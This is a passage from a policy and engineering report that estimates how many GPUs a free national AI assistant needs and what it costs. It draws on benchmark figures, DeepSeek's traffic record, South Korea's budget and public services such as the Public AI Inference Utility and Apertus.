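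Most adults read about four words a second, or five to six tokens, so 25 tokens per second is comfortable for an ordinary answer. But if the model generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, a resident would wait two minutes for the first useful word at 25 tokens per second and one minute at 50. A public service could turn off long reasoning for simple questions, which would shorten waits and reduce the number of GPUs needed.

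An operator can also serve different uses at different speeds, reserving some GPUs for voice conversations, where pauses are obvious, and running the rest with large batches. The same GPUs can do either job, so software can change how many are assigned to each during the day.

### Measured throughput

Published throughput figures for large open models differ by a factor of more than 300, mostly because the tests measure different work. MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks run by the consortium MLCommons. Its DeepSeek R1 test uses reasoning questions and counts only output tokens. The newer MLPerf Endpoints test uses long agent sessions. SemiAnalysis' InferenceX counts input and output tokens together, so the table converts its totals into estimated output.

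| Model and task | Hardware | Tokens per second for each user | Output tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning questions | 8 B200s | at least 12.5 | 7,000 |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning questions | 288 GB300s | at least 12.5 | 7,000 |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning questions | 72 Vera Rubins (preview) | at least 12.5 | 16,300 |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning questions | 72 GB300s | at least 67 | 3,600 |
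| DeepSeek R1, reasoning questions | 72 Vera Rubins (preview) | at least 67 | 9,100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, chat with long prompts | B200s | 75 | about 300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | B300s | 50 | about 220 |
| Kimi K3, agents | 48 GB300s | 56 | 46 |
| Kimi K3, agents | 32 Vera Rubins (provisional) | 50 | 1,290 |

The R1 rows show results from NVIDIA's performance hub divided by the number of GPUs. The figures are high because R1 is fairly small by current standards and the companies that submitted results tuned their systems for this test.

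DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives results at 4 bits for prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, measured between June and August 2026. Its headline figure is 1,599 tokens per second per GPU when each user gets 50 tokens per second. With different software, the same page gives 2,742 tokens per second per GPU when each user gets 75. The higher figure is the better guide to what the GPU can do, because a system that delivers 75 tokens per second to each user also meets a target of 50. Only a ninth of the 2,742 tokens are output, or about 300 per second.

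SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports 71,955 tokens per second per GPU for coding agents, 45 times the headline figure for chat. Nearly all of these are input tokens, most of which the system reads from the cache. The recorded sessions have a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per step, so only about 0.3% of the tokens are output, or roughly 220 per second per GPU. A planner who treated all 71,955 tokens as output would buy far too few GPUs.

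*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that, running Kimi K3, the 48 GB300s handled 48 requests at once, one per GPU, while the 32 Vera Rubins handled 1,024. Koparkar works for NVIDIA, which makes both systems and compared them at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user. GB300s seem to need very small batches to reach that speed with K3, so the gap would probably be narrower at 25 tokens per second. The low figure for the older generation is still believable. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports a peak of 9,890 total tokens per second per GPU with coding agents, which works out at about 31 output tokens per second.

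A free chat assistant would fall between these extremes, with shorter prompts than the agent tests and longer ones than the R1 test. The best check on the benchmarks is a record of real traffic. DeepSeek published one on 1 March 2025, when it was serving its V3 and R1 models on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures for 24 hours from noon on 27 February:

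- 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache
- 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 per second for each user
- an average of 4,989 tokens in the KV cache for each token produced
- about 73,700 input tokens per second on a prefill server with eight GPUs, including cached tokens
- about 14,800 output tokens per second on a decode server with eight GPUs

The last figure comes to 1,850 tokens per second per GPU, excluding the prefill servers. At these rates, DeepSeek needed about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, consistent with its reported average of 227. Averaged over all of its roughly 1,800 GPUs, output was about 1,070 tokens per second per GPU. Newer GPUs are much faster, but the leading open models are also larger, so this 2025 figure is a more plausible starting point for a chat service than the top rows of the table.

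DeepSeek estimated that the GPUs cost about $87,000 a day, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU per hour. It calculated a theoretical profit margin of 545% by assuming that every token earned the full R1 price, although people used the website and app for free.

### What the service needs besides GPUs

An operator has to buy enough servers for the busiest hour. DeepSeek's peak was 278 servers, 23% above its average, with users spread across many countries. Demand from a single country would probably vary more because most residents sleep at the same time, and a tax deadline or the launch of the service could push the peak much higher. The operator also needs spare servers in case hardware fails. If a model copy spans eight GPUs and one fails, every conversation on that copy stops until the router moves it elsewhere. When demand exceeds capacity, the service can make people wait or send simple questions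 to a smaller model, but someone has to build and test both options beforehand.

*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts the power draw of a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GB200 GPUs at about 120 to 140 kilowatts. An ordinary government server room cannot supply that much power to one rack or remove the heat.

Software updates can increase throughput as much as new hardware can. StorageReview reports two MLPerf results for DeepSeek R1 on GB300s, submitted six months apart, in which throughput rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per GPU on the same type of machine. An operator that had kept the original software would have needed almost three times as many GPUs for the same traffic. Existing software may not fully work with a new model. When SemiAnalysis first ran Kimi K3 on B200s, it had to split the model across servers, and the program that drafts tokens ahead did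 not work with that setup.

Search is a separate system. For the question about housing benefit, it has to find the current rule, preferably on an official page, and add the relevant passage to the prompt. Somebody must keep the index up to date and remove superseded pages. Each passage also adds to prefill, so a search that returns ten long pages can take more computing time than generating the answer.

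Even specialist companies make mistakes when they run open models. In Artificial Analysis's comparison, 24 of the 103 services scored below the reference because they cut off long replies, reasoned less than the settings called for, mishandled requests to tools or ended connections too early. One service limited GLM-5.3 to 16,384 tokens of output and scored 7.6% on a set of hard science questions, while the reference scored 63.6%. Residents would blame the model for such errors, so an operator needs engineers to repeat these tests after every change.

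Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping two on duty would take about ten. The service also needs staff to help residents who cannot sign in, and to act on reports of dangerous or false answers at night and in each of the country's official languages.

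## How many processors a national service needs, and what it costs

A free assistant with 3 million daily users needs about 400 to 600 GPUs if each person gets a few short answers a day. At late-2026 prices, 400 GPUs and the staff to run them cost about $13 million a year if the state buys the machines and $27 million if it rents them by the hour. If people get ten times as much text, the service needs ten times as many GPUs.

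### The capacity formula

An operator can calculate how many GPUs it needs with one formula:

GPUs = (daily users × tokens per user per day × peak-to-average ratio) / (86,400 × tokens per second per GPU)

The first two terms give the number of tokens the service must produce in a day. Dividing by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, gives the average per second. Multiplying that average by the peak-to-average ratio gives the rate in the busiest period.

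Both halves of the formula have to count the same kind of token. Except where noted, the figures below count output tokens.

The peak ratio is hard to guess before launch. If residents spread their questions evenly over 16 waking hours, the ratio would be 1.5. If the busiest hour were twice as busy as the average waking hour, it would be 3. A ratio of 6 allows for surges in use, such as at a tax deadline or in the service's first week. Halving the ratio halves the number of GPUs needed, so a trial to measure it could save more than it costs.

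### Two Korean estimates, a factor of 14 apart

The number of people a national service can serve with a given number of GPUs depends heavily on the assumptions, as an estimate for South Korea's planned service shows. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, a Korea Times article from July, Nam (2026) calculated how many people could be served by 256 B200 GPUs, which is how many the government then planned to give each operator. Nam took a throughput of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU from Nvidia's benchmark for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Nam also assumed that each user would ask four questions a day and get a 500-token reply to each, and that peak demand would be six times the average. On these assumptions, the 256 GPUs could serve about 18.4 million daily users.

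On 1 September, the science ministry gave a much lower estimate of how many people each GPU can serve. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) quotes Gong Jin-ho, who heads AI policy planning at the ministry, as saying that about 2,000 rented B200s could serve about 10 million daily users. That is about 5,000 users per GPU, compared with 72,000 in Nam's calculation. At Nam's rate, 2,000 GPUs would serve 144 million people a day, nearly three times the country's population.

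Gong did not break the figure down, but several ordinary changes to Nam's assumptions would together account for the difference. The table shows one possible combination.

| Change to Nam's assumptions | Effect on the number of GPUs |
|---|---|
| Replies average 1,500 tokens, not 500 | × 3 |
| A larger model halves the output of each GPU | × 2 |
| The operator adds GPUs to read prompts, in the proportion DeepSeek used | × 1.7 |
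| The operator keeps about 30% of its GPUs spare | × 1.4 |
| All four together | × 14 |

Model size alone probably does not explain the gap. In the MLPerf test, each B200 still produced 7,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, which has almost ten times as many weights as Llama 3.3. Long prompts appear to reduce output much more than model size does, judging by the 300 tokens per second for the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro.

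Nam similarly cautions that the estimate holds only if operators use light, well-optimised models, the number of users does not surge, and questions stay short and simple. Nam adds that some Korean companies are building models with more than 500 billion weights, and that the service is meant for people unfamiliar with AI, whose conversations may run long.

The ministry's ratio is safer for planning. With Nam's figures of 2,000 tokens a day and a peak ratio of 6, it works out at about 700 tokens per second per GPU, which is in the same range as DeepSeek's record of real traffic. But the ratio is not necessarily cautious, because Gong called it sufficient while defending a budget, and the programme also includes agents, which could use far more than 2,000 tokens a day.

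### A worked example

Suppose a country expects 3 million daily users and a peak ratio of 6. The table compares an assumed throughput of 3,000 tokens per second per GPU with the 1,070 that DeepSeek averaged over one day in February 2025.

| Output tokens per user per day | What that might be | GPUs at 3,000 tokens per second (assumed) | GPUs at 1,070 tokens per second (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
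| 2,000 | Four or five short answers | 139 | 389 |
| 20,000 | Six answers with long reasoning | 1,390 | 3,890 |
| 1,000,000 | An agent that writes for hours | 69,400 | 195,000 |

DeepSeek's figure is the better basis for a budget because it comes from real traffic and counts the prefill GPUs. A rough check with newer equipment gives a similar result. Each B200 running DeepSeek V4 Pro handled 2,742 tokens per second, input and output combined, while giving every user 75 tokens per second. In 2025, DeepSeek's users sent about 1.6 tokens of uncached input for each token of output. With that mix, a B200 would write about 1,060 tokens per second if reading a token took as much work as writing one. Writing takes more work, which would lower the figure, but a service that gave each user 25 tokens per second could raise it again by running larger batches.

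At the ministry's ratio of 5,000 users per GPU, 3 million users would need 600 GPUs. A government planning a chat service of this size should therefore expect to need about 400 to 600 GPUs, unless it picks a small model.

The figures for agents depend on whether the forecast includes input tokens, which make up nearly all of an agent's tokens. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, a million tokens of input and output combined would cover only about seven steps, in which the model writes about 3,000 tokens. If the forecast includes only output, few residents would use a million tokens every day, because a model writing 50 tokens per second takes five and a half hours to produce that many.

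Each B300 running coding agents handled 71,955 tokens per second, counting tokens of all kinds. If 3 million people each used a million such tokens a day, the service would need about 2,900 GPUs at the same peak ratio, a small fraction of the number in the table. Much of the saving comes from the cache, so an operator whose cache was too small would need many more GPUs.

### Renting or buying

The hourly rent for a B200 varies by a factor of two between sellers. Silicon Data, which tracks computing prices, lists its B200 rental index at $6.94 for November 2026 in *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for 28 November. In August, Beam's *NVIDIA B200 Pricing* put the median list price of 20 providers at $6.70, while Amazon's cloud service charged $14.24.

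Committing to a three-year contract cuts the median GPU rental price by 48%, according to NewsBTC's *Hyperscalers List GPUs at Nearly 2× the GPU-Cloud Price, Fluence Research Finds* (2026), a press release about a market survey. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, estimates that buying a server with eight B200s would cost $450,000 to $550,000.

The next table applies these prices to 400 B200s (50 servers), enough for 3 million light users in the worked example. It assumes 30 staff at an average cost of $100,000 each. For the purchased cluster, it also assumes that the servers last four years, that each GPU with its share of the server and cooling draws 2 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that space and repairs cost 10% of the purchase price each year.

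| Arrangement | GPUs, $ million a year | Power, space and repairs, $ million | Staff, $ million | Total, $ million | Per daily user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent at Amazon's list price | 49.9 | in the rent | 3.0 | 52.9 | $18 |
| Rent by the hour at $6.94 | 24.3 | in the rent | 3.0 | 27.3 | $9 |
| Rent for three years at 48% less | 12.6 | in the rent | 3.0 | 15.6 | $5 |
| Buy for $25 million | 6.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 | $4 |

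Electricity accounts for only about $1 million of the purchased cluster's cost. The purchase price equals about 9,000 hours of rent at $6.94 an hour, so a server that runs continuously pays for itself in just over a year. Buying has a much smaller advantage over a three-year contract, and that advantage could disappear once the operator has paid interest and bought the network that connects the servers.

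Buying also takes longer, because the state first needs a building with enough power and cooling. It has to decide how many GPUs to buy before it knows how many people will use the service. When a faster GPU such as the Vera Rubin arrives, an operator that rents by the month can switch to it, while one that owns its machines has to sell them or wait.

Renters cannot count on finding GPUs when they need them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that every type of GPU was sold out for hourly rental in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, although the H100 was already an old model. An owner's machines can therefore hold their value longer than a four-year replacement plan assumes.

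Rents kept rising later in the year. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that the hourly price of a B200 rose 28% between May and November, while the price of a two-year contract rose 14%. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% on 1 October. A state that has promised its residents a free service cannot easily pass such increases on to them, so it has good reason to own its basic capacity or rent it under a long contract. It could rent more by the hour when demand peaks, and make people wait when no GPUs are available.

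Small countries pay more per person, because the number of engineers barely depends on the number of users. Two servers would be enough for 100,000 daily users, and renting them would cost about $1 million a year. If the service still needed the same 30 staff, the total would come to about $40 a year per daily user. Several small countries could reduce this cost by sharing a cluster and its engineers.

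### Idle GPUs, token prices and subscriptions

If peak demand is six times the average, a cluster sized for the peak averages one sixth of its capacity over the day. A B200 generating 1,070 tokens per second continuously produces 3.85 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.80 at a rent of $6.94 an hour. At one-sixth load, they cost $10.80.

Commercial hosts can keep their GPUs busier because they have customers in many time zones. Silicon Data estimates that buyers paid an average of $0.65 per million tokens on 21 November, counting input and output together and weighting models by use. DeepSeek's users in 2025 used 4.6 tokens, input and output combined, for each token of output. At that ratio, a million output tokens and the input that goes with them cost $3.00. Renting GPUs by the hour is therefore cheaper than buying tokens only if the GPUs run at more than about 60% of capacity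 on average.

Buying tokens at this price for the 3 million light users would cost about $6.6 million a year, or $2.20 per user. That is about half the cost of the purchased cluster, though the state would still need some staff. If the peak ratio turned out to be 3, the state would need only half as many GPUs, and its own machines would produce tokens for less than the market price.

The comparison is rough because the index covers more than 300 open and closed models, and people may use the cheap ones for work that a national assistant would give to a strong one. The index also fell from $0.79 to $0.65 in a week, and it can fall just because buyers move to cheaper models. A state could still check its own plans against a host's price. If its cluster costs several times as much per token, the operator should be able to explain what the extra money buys, such as keeping conversations on public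 machines.

Sellers' best-case figures are less useful. NVIDIA, which sells B200 GPUs, gives a cost as low as two cents per million tokens for running GPT-OSS-120B, a small open-weight model, on them (*Which cloud provider has the best GPU pricing for AI workloads?*, 2026). At a rent of $6.94 an hour, each GPU would have to process about 96,000 tokens per second to reach that cost. A service running a larger model at one-sixth load would process far fewer.

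Subscriptions cost far more per person than light use of a public cluster. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at $20 a month. At that price, subscriptions for 3 million people would cost $720 million a year, more than 25 times as much as renting the cluster by the hour. The rent per person would match the subscription price only if everyone received about 61,000 tokens a day. However, subscribers get a stronger model and extra tools, and a government that bought millions of subscriptions could expect a discount.

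An operator can also use idle GPUs to translate documents and index archives for public bodies, since most of this work can wait until night. The assistant still needs the same number of GPUs at 8 pm, but other budgets can cover part of the cost. The operator also needs someone to schedule the work and software that stops it quickly when residents return in the morning.

### South Korea's 250 billion won

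South Korea's budget proposal for 2027 included 250 billion won for the national service, listed under a programme to support the use of AI services by the whole population (손, 2026, *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억*). That is 25,000 won a year for each of the 10 million planned daily users, or about $17 at 1,450 won to the dollar.

The 250 billion won includes the rent for the 2,000 B200s. If the government spent all of it on rent, it could pay about 14,300 won, or just under $10, per GPU per hour. At Silicon Data's price, a year's rent would cost about 176 billion won and leave 74 billion for everything else. At the higher price in EconoTimes, it would cost about 242 billion won and leave almost nothing. A contract signed well before the rise in prices, or for longer than a year, would leave more.

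The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*), but it is still unclear whether the programme kept its full 250 billion won. A ZDNet Korea article on the science ministry's final budget names the programme but gives no separate amount for it (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The ministry's total for AI stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). A large cut to the programme therefore seems unlikely, but members could have moved money between programmes within that total.

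The plan covers less than half of the people who might use the service. Nam cites a government estimate that 23 million Koreans use generative AI. If all of them used the free service every day, it would need 4,600 B200s at the ministry's ratio and cost 575 billion won a year at the same spending per user. But many already use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude and may see no reason to switch.

The service is still a small part of the country's spending on AI. According to 서, the same proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won, about 15 times as much, for 10,000 Vera Rubin-class GPUs for developing new models. Doubling the public assistant's capacity would cost less than a tenth of that.

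### Why spending may rise while prices fall

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

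If the trend held for a national assistant, rent would fall from $24 million in 2027 to less than $2 million in 2028 for answers of the same quality. Most of the fall would come from smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones, and from better serving software. The operator would have to adopt both to benefit, and would have to check that the smaller model still writes the country's languages well.

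A lower cost per token may not reduce total spending. If each resident's use rose from 2,000 tokens a day to 26,000, the increase would cancel a 13-fold fall in cost per token. A switch from short answers to long reasoning would account for most of such an increase. Residents would also compare the service with the newest commercial models, and an operator that replaced its model each year with one close to the frontier would spend much of the saving on better models.

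South Korea expects this kind of growth. The science ministry told the president in July that it would develop the chatbot into a personal agent for every citizen from 2027. Staff costs will not fall 13-fold either, and the rent per GPU has recently gone up. A government would do better to set a yearly budget and adjust the service to fit it than to promise a fixed service and count on prices falling.

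### Keeping unlimited use within a budget

If the service promises unlimited use, a small share of very heavy users could greatly increase its cost. Nam points out that free, unlimited access could attract people who now pay for AI and have large amounts of work for it. In the worked example, 3 million light users generate 6 billion tokens a day. If 6,000 of them, or 0.2%, each ran agents that wrote a million tokens a day, demand would double. If 1% did, demand would rise sixfold, and the service would need about 2,330 GPUs instead of 389 at the same peak ratio.

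A daily quota would limit heavy use. With a quota of 20,000 tokens per person, the heaviest 1% would add only about 9% to total demand, and most residents would never reach the limit. To enforce the quota, the operator would have to limit each person to one account. It may also want to allow exceptions, since a blind resident who has the assistant read out and explain documents all day could reach the limit through ordinary use.

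A service could reduce its peak demand, though not the total amount of work, by answering chat at once and putting long tasks in a queue, with an estimate of when they will finish. For example, an agent's comparison of 40 rental contracts is still useful if it is ready the next morning. The 389 GPUs in the example can generate 36 billion tokens a day, but light use takes only 6 billion. The other 30 billion would be just enough for the 1% of residents who each want a million tokens a day, if all their work could wait for idle GPUs. In practice, some of it could not wait, and the operator would want to keep some capacity in reserve.

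Using a smaller model by default reduces the computation each answer needs. The service would need about 111 GPUs instead of 389 if a small model generated 80% of the output at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and a large model generated the rest at 1,070. This is a best case, because the 10,000 figure, which Nam took from Nvidia for Llama 3.3, makes little allowance for long prompts.

SK Telecom has a model with 7 billion weights as well as the much larger A.X K1. Nam warns that small models may struggle with complex questions and with connecting to public services, which the government wants the assistant to do. Routing a question about housing benefit to the small model saves a fraction of a cent, but a wrong answer could cost the resident a month's rent. The operator should therefore test the small model on real questions about benefits, tax and health before using it by default for those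 topics, and should let residents ask for the large model.

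## Public research computers and donated capacity as a free service

Some governments already own the GPUs that a free assistant would need. Alps, Switzerland's research supercomputer, has 10,752 GPUs. A chat service with 3 million light users would occupy about 4% to 6% of them. But research centres usually give machine time to scientific projects, not to residents. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that opened in September 2025, gets around this by borrowing machines from research centres and companies and letting anyone use them free.

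### How the Inference Utility works

The Utility has a chat page, a group of model servers and a router that connects them. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that the servers run vLLM on clusters donated by public bodies and companies. The router sends each request to one of these clusters, regardless of country. The operators can write separate standing instructions for each country and give the model a collection of national documents to consult. Developers can also connect their own programs to the models. This was free for up to 20 requests a minute when Hugging Face (2025) added the Utility to its website.

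The Utility opened on 2 September 2025, the day Swiss researchers released their model Apertus. Public AI says more than 15,000 people and 300 developers used the Utility in its first week. Its early partners included Amazon's cloud service AWS, the national computing centres of Switzerland and Australia, and Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre.

Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes how the team planned capacity for the launch. The team put the peak at Meta's Llama 3 launch at 5,000 simultaneous users and set its own target at half that. AWS supplied three groups of eight A100 GPUs in Zurich, with $124,000 in credits for three months, or about $2.40 per GPU-hour. Jülich and the cloud company Exoscale handled much of the remaining traffic.

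Launching the service took more than GPUs. vLLM did not support Apertus's design until a few weeks before the release. Amazon's sign-in service capped the rate of logins, and its email service limited the number of verification messages. The team had little time to find such problems because the Swiss researchers had approached it only six weeks before the launch, according to the notes of a project meeting, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025).

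At the end of November 2025, Public AI began running smaller models on ordinary Intel processors. These processors read memory far more slowly than GPUs, but a model with 8 billion weights is small enough for them to serve at reasonable cost. The Intel machines have since hosted Apertus 8B, the European model EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models. In July 2026, the Utility added Apertus 1.5. Visitors can chat with the 8B version without logging in, but need a free account for the 70B version, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

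### Usage and funding after the launch

It is unclear how many people use the Utility now. The notes of the November 2025 meeting give a figure of 1,534 active users, with a warning that it is unreliable, and don't specify whether it covers a moment, a day or a month. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* (Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, June 2026) reports that the Utility had served "thousands of active users daily" since its launch. Its authors work for AWS, Intel and Public AI, so they have an interest in a high number. Even 9,000 daily users would equal only about 0.1% of the Swiss population, and the Utility is open to people worldwide.

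Public AI's funding is not yet stable. At launch, Public AI said that donated GPU time and advertising subsidies paid for free access, and that it intended to rely on states and institutions in the long run. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as funders. It describes advertising and paid subscriptions as future options, which suggests that neither had brought in much money by February 2026. It also reports that supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to work with the Swiss researchers.

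Public AI does not require institutions to pay for the computing that runs their models. But its *Become a Model Partner* describes free computing as a pilot period and urges each institution to help find donors for it. The 70B version of Apertus was still free in September 2026, according to *Apertus 1.5*, a guide by the Zurich digital agency Liip. The Utility has therefore stayed free for at least a year, longer than the original AWS credits were meant to last.

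For a government, the main weakness of this arrangement is that nobody is obliged to provide the service to residents. A research centre can take its GPUs back for a large experiment, and a company can stop giving credits once the publicity has passed. The router protects against the loss of any one donor, but not against several withdrawing together, as could happen if GPU prices rose and every donor found a paying customer.

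### Apertus

Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The model has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. Training the larger version took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 GPUs.

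Apertus, like OLMo and Alia, is among the most open releases. Its team published the weights, code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions under permissive licences. The team left out web pages whose owners had blocked AI companies from collecting them, including pages copied before the block was added. It also used a training method that discourages the model from memorising passages word for word. A government lawyer can find out far more about what went into Apertus than about what went into Kimi K3.1 Pro.

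Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing was worth $36 million to $100 million. The lower figure covers only the final training run, at $6 per GPU-hour, and the higher one includes experiments, at $10. CSCS charges its own users much less. In July 2026, a node with four GPUs cost CHF 2.69 an hour, according to CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service*, so the final run would have cost about CHF 4 million at that rate. The rate is probably so much lower because users of a public machine do not pay the full cost of building it.

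The first version of Apertus was weak for its time. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while GPT-5 scored more than 92%. Sanders and Schneier compare it to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022. Users soon found glaring errors. SwissCommunity's *Apertus* quotes a journalist who got the false answer that Chillon Castle, on Lake Geneva, was originally a small fortified village in the middle of the lake.

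Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, put the model's first version about two years behind the best American models. The strongest open-weight models trail by about three months.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can interpret images, reason before it answers and take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Liip tested it in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about Zurich. The new version gave more useful answers and was more likely to decline when it lacked information, but its answers were still less fully supported by the sources than those of commercial models. Some of the errors came from the search software, which in one case passed the model an outdated figure for Zurich's population. By September, Liip had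 not used Apertus for any client.

Apertus does better at translation. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, according to CSCS (2026). The cantonal migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. Artificialy's own tests also favour Apertus for Switzerland's four national languages, though the company sells this kind of work. These results suggest that a state could use Apertus for translation and choose a stronger model for general questions.

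The researchers did not intend Apertus as a finished product for the public, and they released it without a chat page. Residents of Switzerland, which paid for the model, therefore had to use an American non-profit's service to chat with it, and some of their conversations ran on Amazon's machines in Zurich.

### Services for universities

Universities have gone further than governments in running open models for large groups of people. Their user numbers are naturally limited, their users already have logins, and many have their own computing centre.

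GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, launched Chat AI in February 2024. Anyone with an account on Germany's Academic Cloud can use Chat AI's open models free, and GWDG says it runs them entirely on its own hardware and stores no user data. Members of the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), for example, sign in with their usual university login, according to TUHH's *Fact sheet*. Kirchner (2024) reports that the federal research ministry has funded KISSKI, the AI service centre behind Chat AI, since October 2022.

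Chat AI also offers closed models from OpenAI and other companies, but GWDG has had to restrict them. GWDG says it is happy to give its open models more of its own computing power but has only a limited budget for outside services, so it cut off OpenAI's models for users outside Lower Saxony and the Max Planck institutes (GWDG's *Changes to Chat AI Model Availability*). From 25 May 2026, it also limited each organisation's use of all external models, as it turned its AI services from a research project into a core offering (GWDG's *Introduction of usage restrictions for external AI models*).

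GWDG pays more when more people use a closed model. If demand rises on its own servers, users wait longer or the centre assigns more GPUs, which it has already paid for. Owning the machines therefore protects a free service from sudden costs, at least until the machines are full.

A much smaller installation can serve a single university. *Building UniGPT* (Radas, 2024) describes the University of Münster's service, which runs on eight Nvidia A40 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Each model in regular use runs on two GPUs, whose combined 96 gigabytes can hold a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits with some room for conversations. The eight GPUs total 384 gigabytes, about a quarter of what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at 4 bits, so a university with this equipment cannot run the leading open models.

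The City University of New York (CUNY), by contrast, has bought no GPUs for its service. The CUNY AI Lab pays to use open-weight models through Amazon, Cloudflare and OpenRouter, and can change supplier without changing the model. In July 2026, the open models it used cost $0.87 to $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $12 to $30 for leading closed models.

CUNY has about 225,000 students. If each received 2,000 output tokens a day, the output would cost about $720,000 a year at GLM-5.2's price and $4.9 million at GPT-5.5's. The lab has a fixed budget and has focused on faculty and graduate students, so actual use is probably much lower. Its approach would suit a small country that wanted to start quickly, but conversations would pass through companies' machines.

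### Why research computers rarely serve residents

The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, received 10 million GPU-hours a year on Alps. That equals about 1,140 GPUs running continuously, roughly two to three times what a chat service for 3 million light users would need. At CSCS's rate, 400 GPUs would cost CHF 2.4 million a year, about a tenth of the cost of renting the same number of B200s by the hour. Capacity and price are therefore not the main obstacles in Switzerland, although any GPUs that served residents would be unavailable for research. Ibrahim reports that people already dispute how much of the public machine Apertus should receive.

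Research computers work on a schedule that suits experiments. Scientists submit a job to a queue, and the software starts it when enough processors are free. The job ends when it finishes or reaches a time limit. CSCS extended that limit to 48 hours for Apertus, and the team wrote its software so that each job queued the next. At that scale, hardware or software failed every few hours. The team lost little work because it saved its progress frequently, but a resident in the middle of a conversation would notice every such failure.

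A computing centre can set aside part of its machine for permanent services. CSCS did this in July 2026, when it opened an inference service for Swiss academics that offers Apertus 1.5, GLM-5.3 and several other open models. Users can send requests at any time without waiting in the job queue, but CSCS warns them to expect interruptions because the service runs on a single installation. It also withdrew GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 16 November, about four months after launch. A researcher can switch to a newer model in an afternoon, but a national operator would first have to repeat its tests on benefits, tax and health.

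Access rules are a greater obstacle for residents. CSCS admits only members of approved projects and deducts their use from the project's allocation. The large public computing programmes in the United States and Europe also expect applicants to have a project. The table shows the programmes as they stood in the second half of 2025 and draws mainly on *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025).

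| Programme | Computing power | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot, US | Equal to about 5,000 H100s, partly from company donations | Researchers, educators, students, non-profits and small businesses |
| EuroHPC, EU | Shared supercomputers such as LUMI and Leonardo | Researchers in academia, public bodies and industry |
| AI Factories, EU | Nine new supercomputers planned, tripling EuroHPC's AI capacity | Researchers, start-ups and established companies |
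| CalCompute, California | None yet; the state was studying the idea | Start-ups and non-profit researchers |

EuroHPC gives researchers free access to its supercomputers, but companies have to publish the results of their work. This condition is reasonable for an experiment, but a resident who asks about housing benefit has no results to publish. To admit residents, a government would have to change the programme's terms or buy a separate share of a machine for public use.

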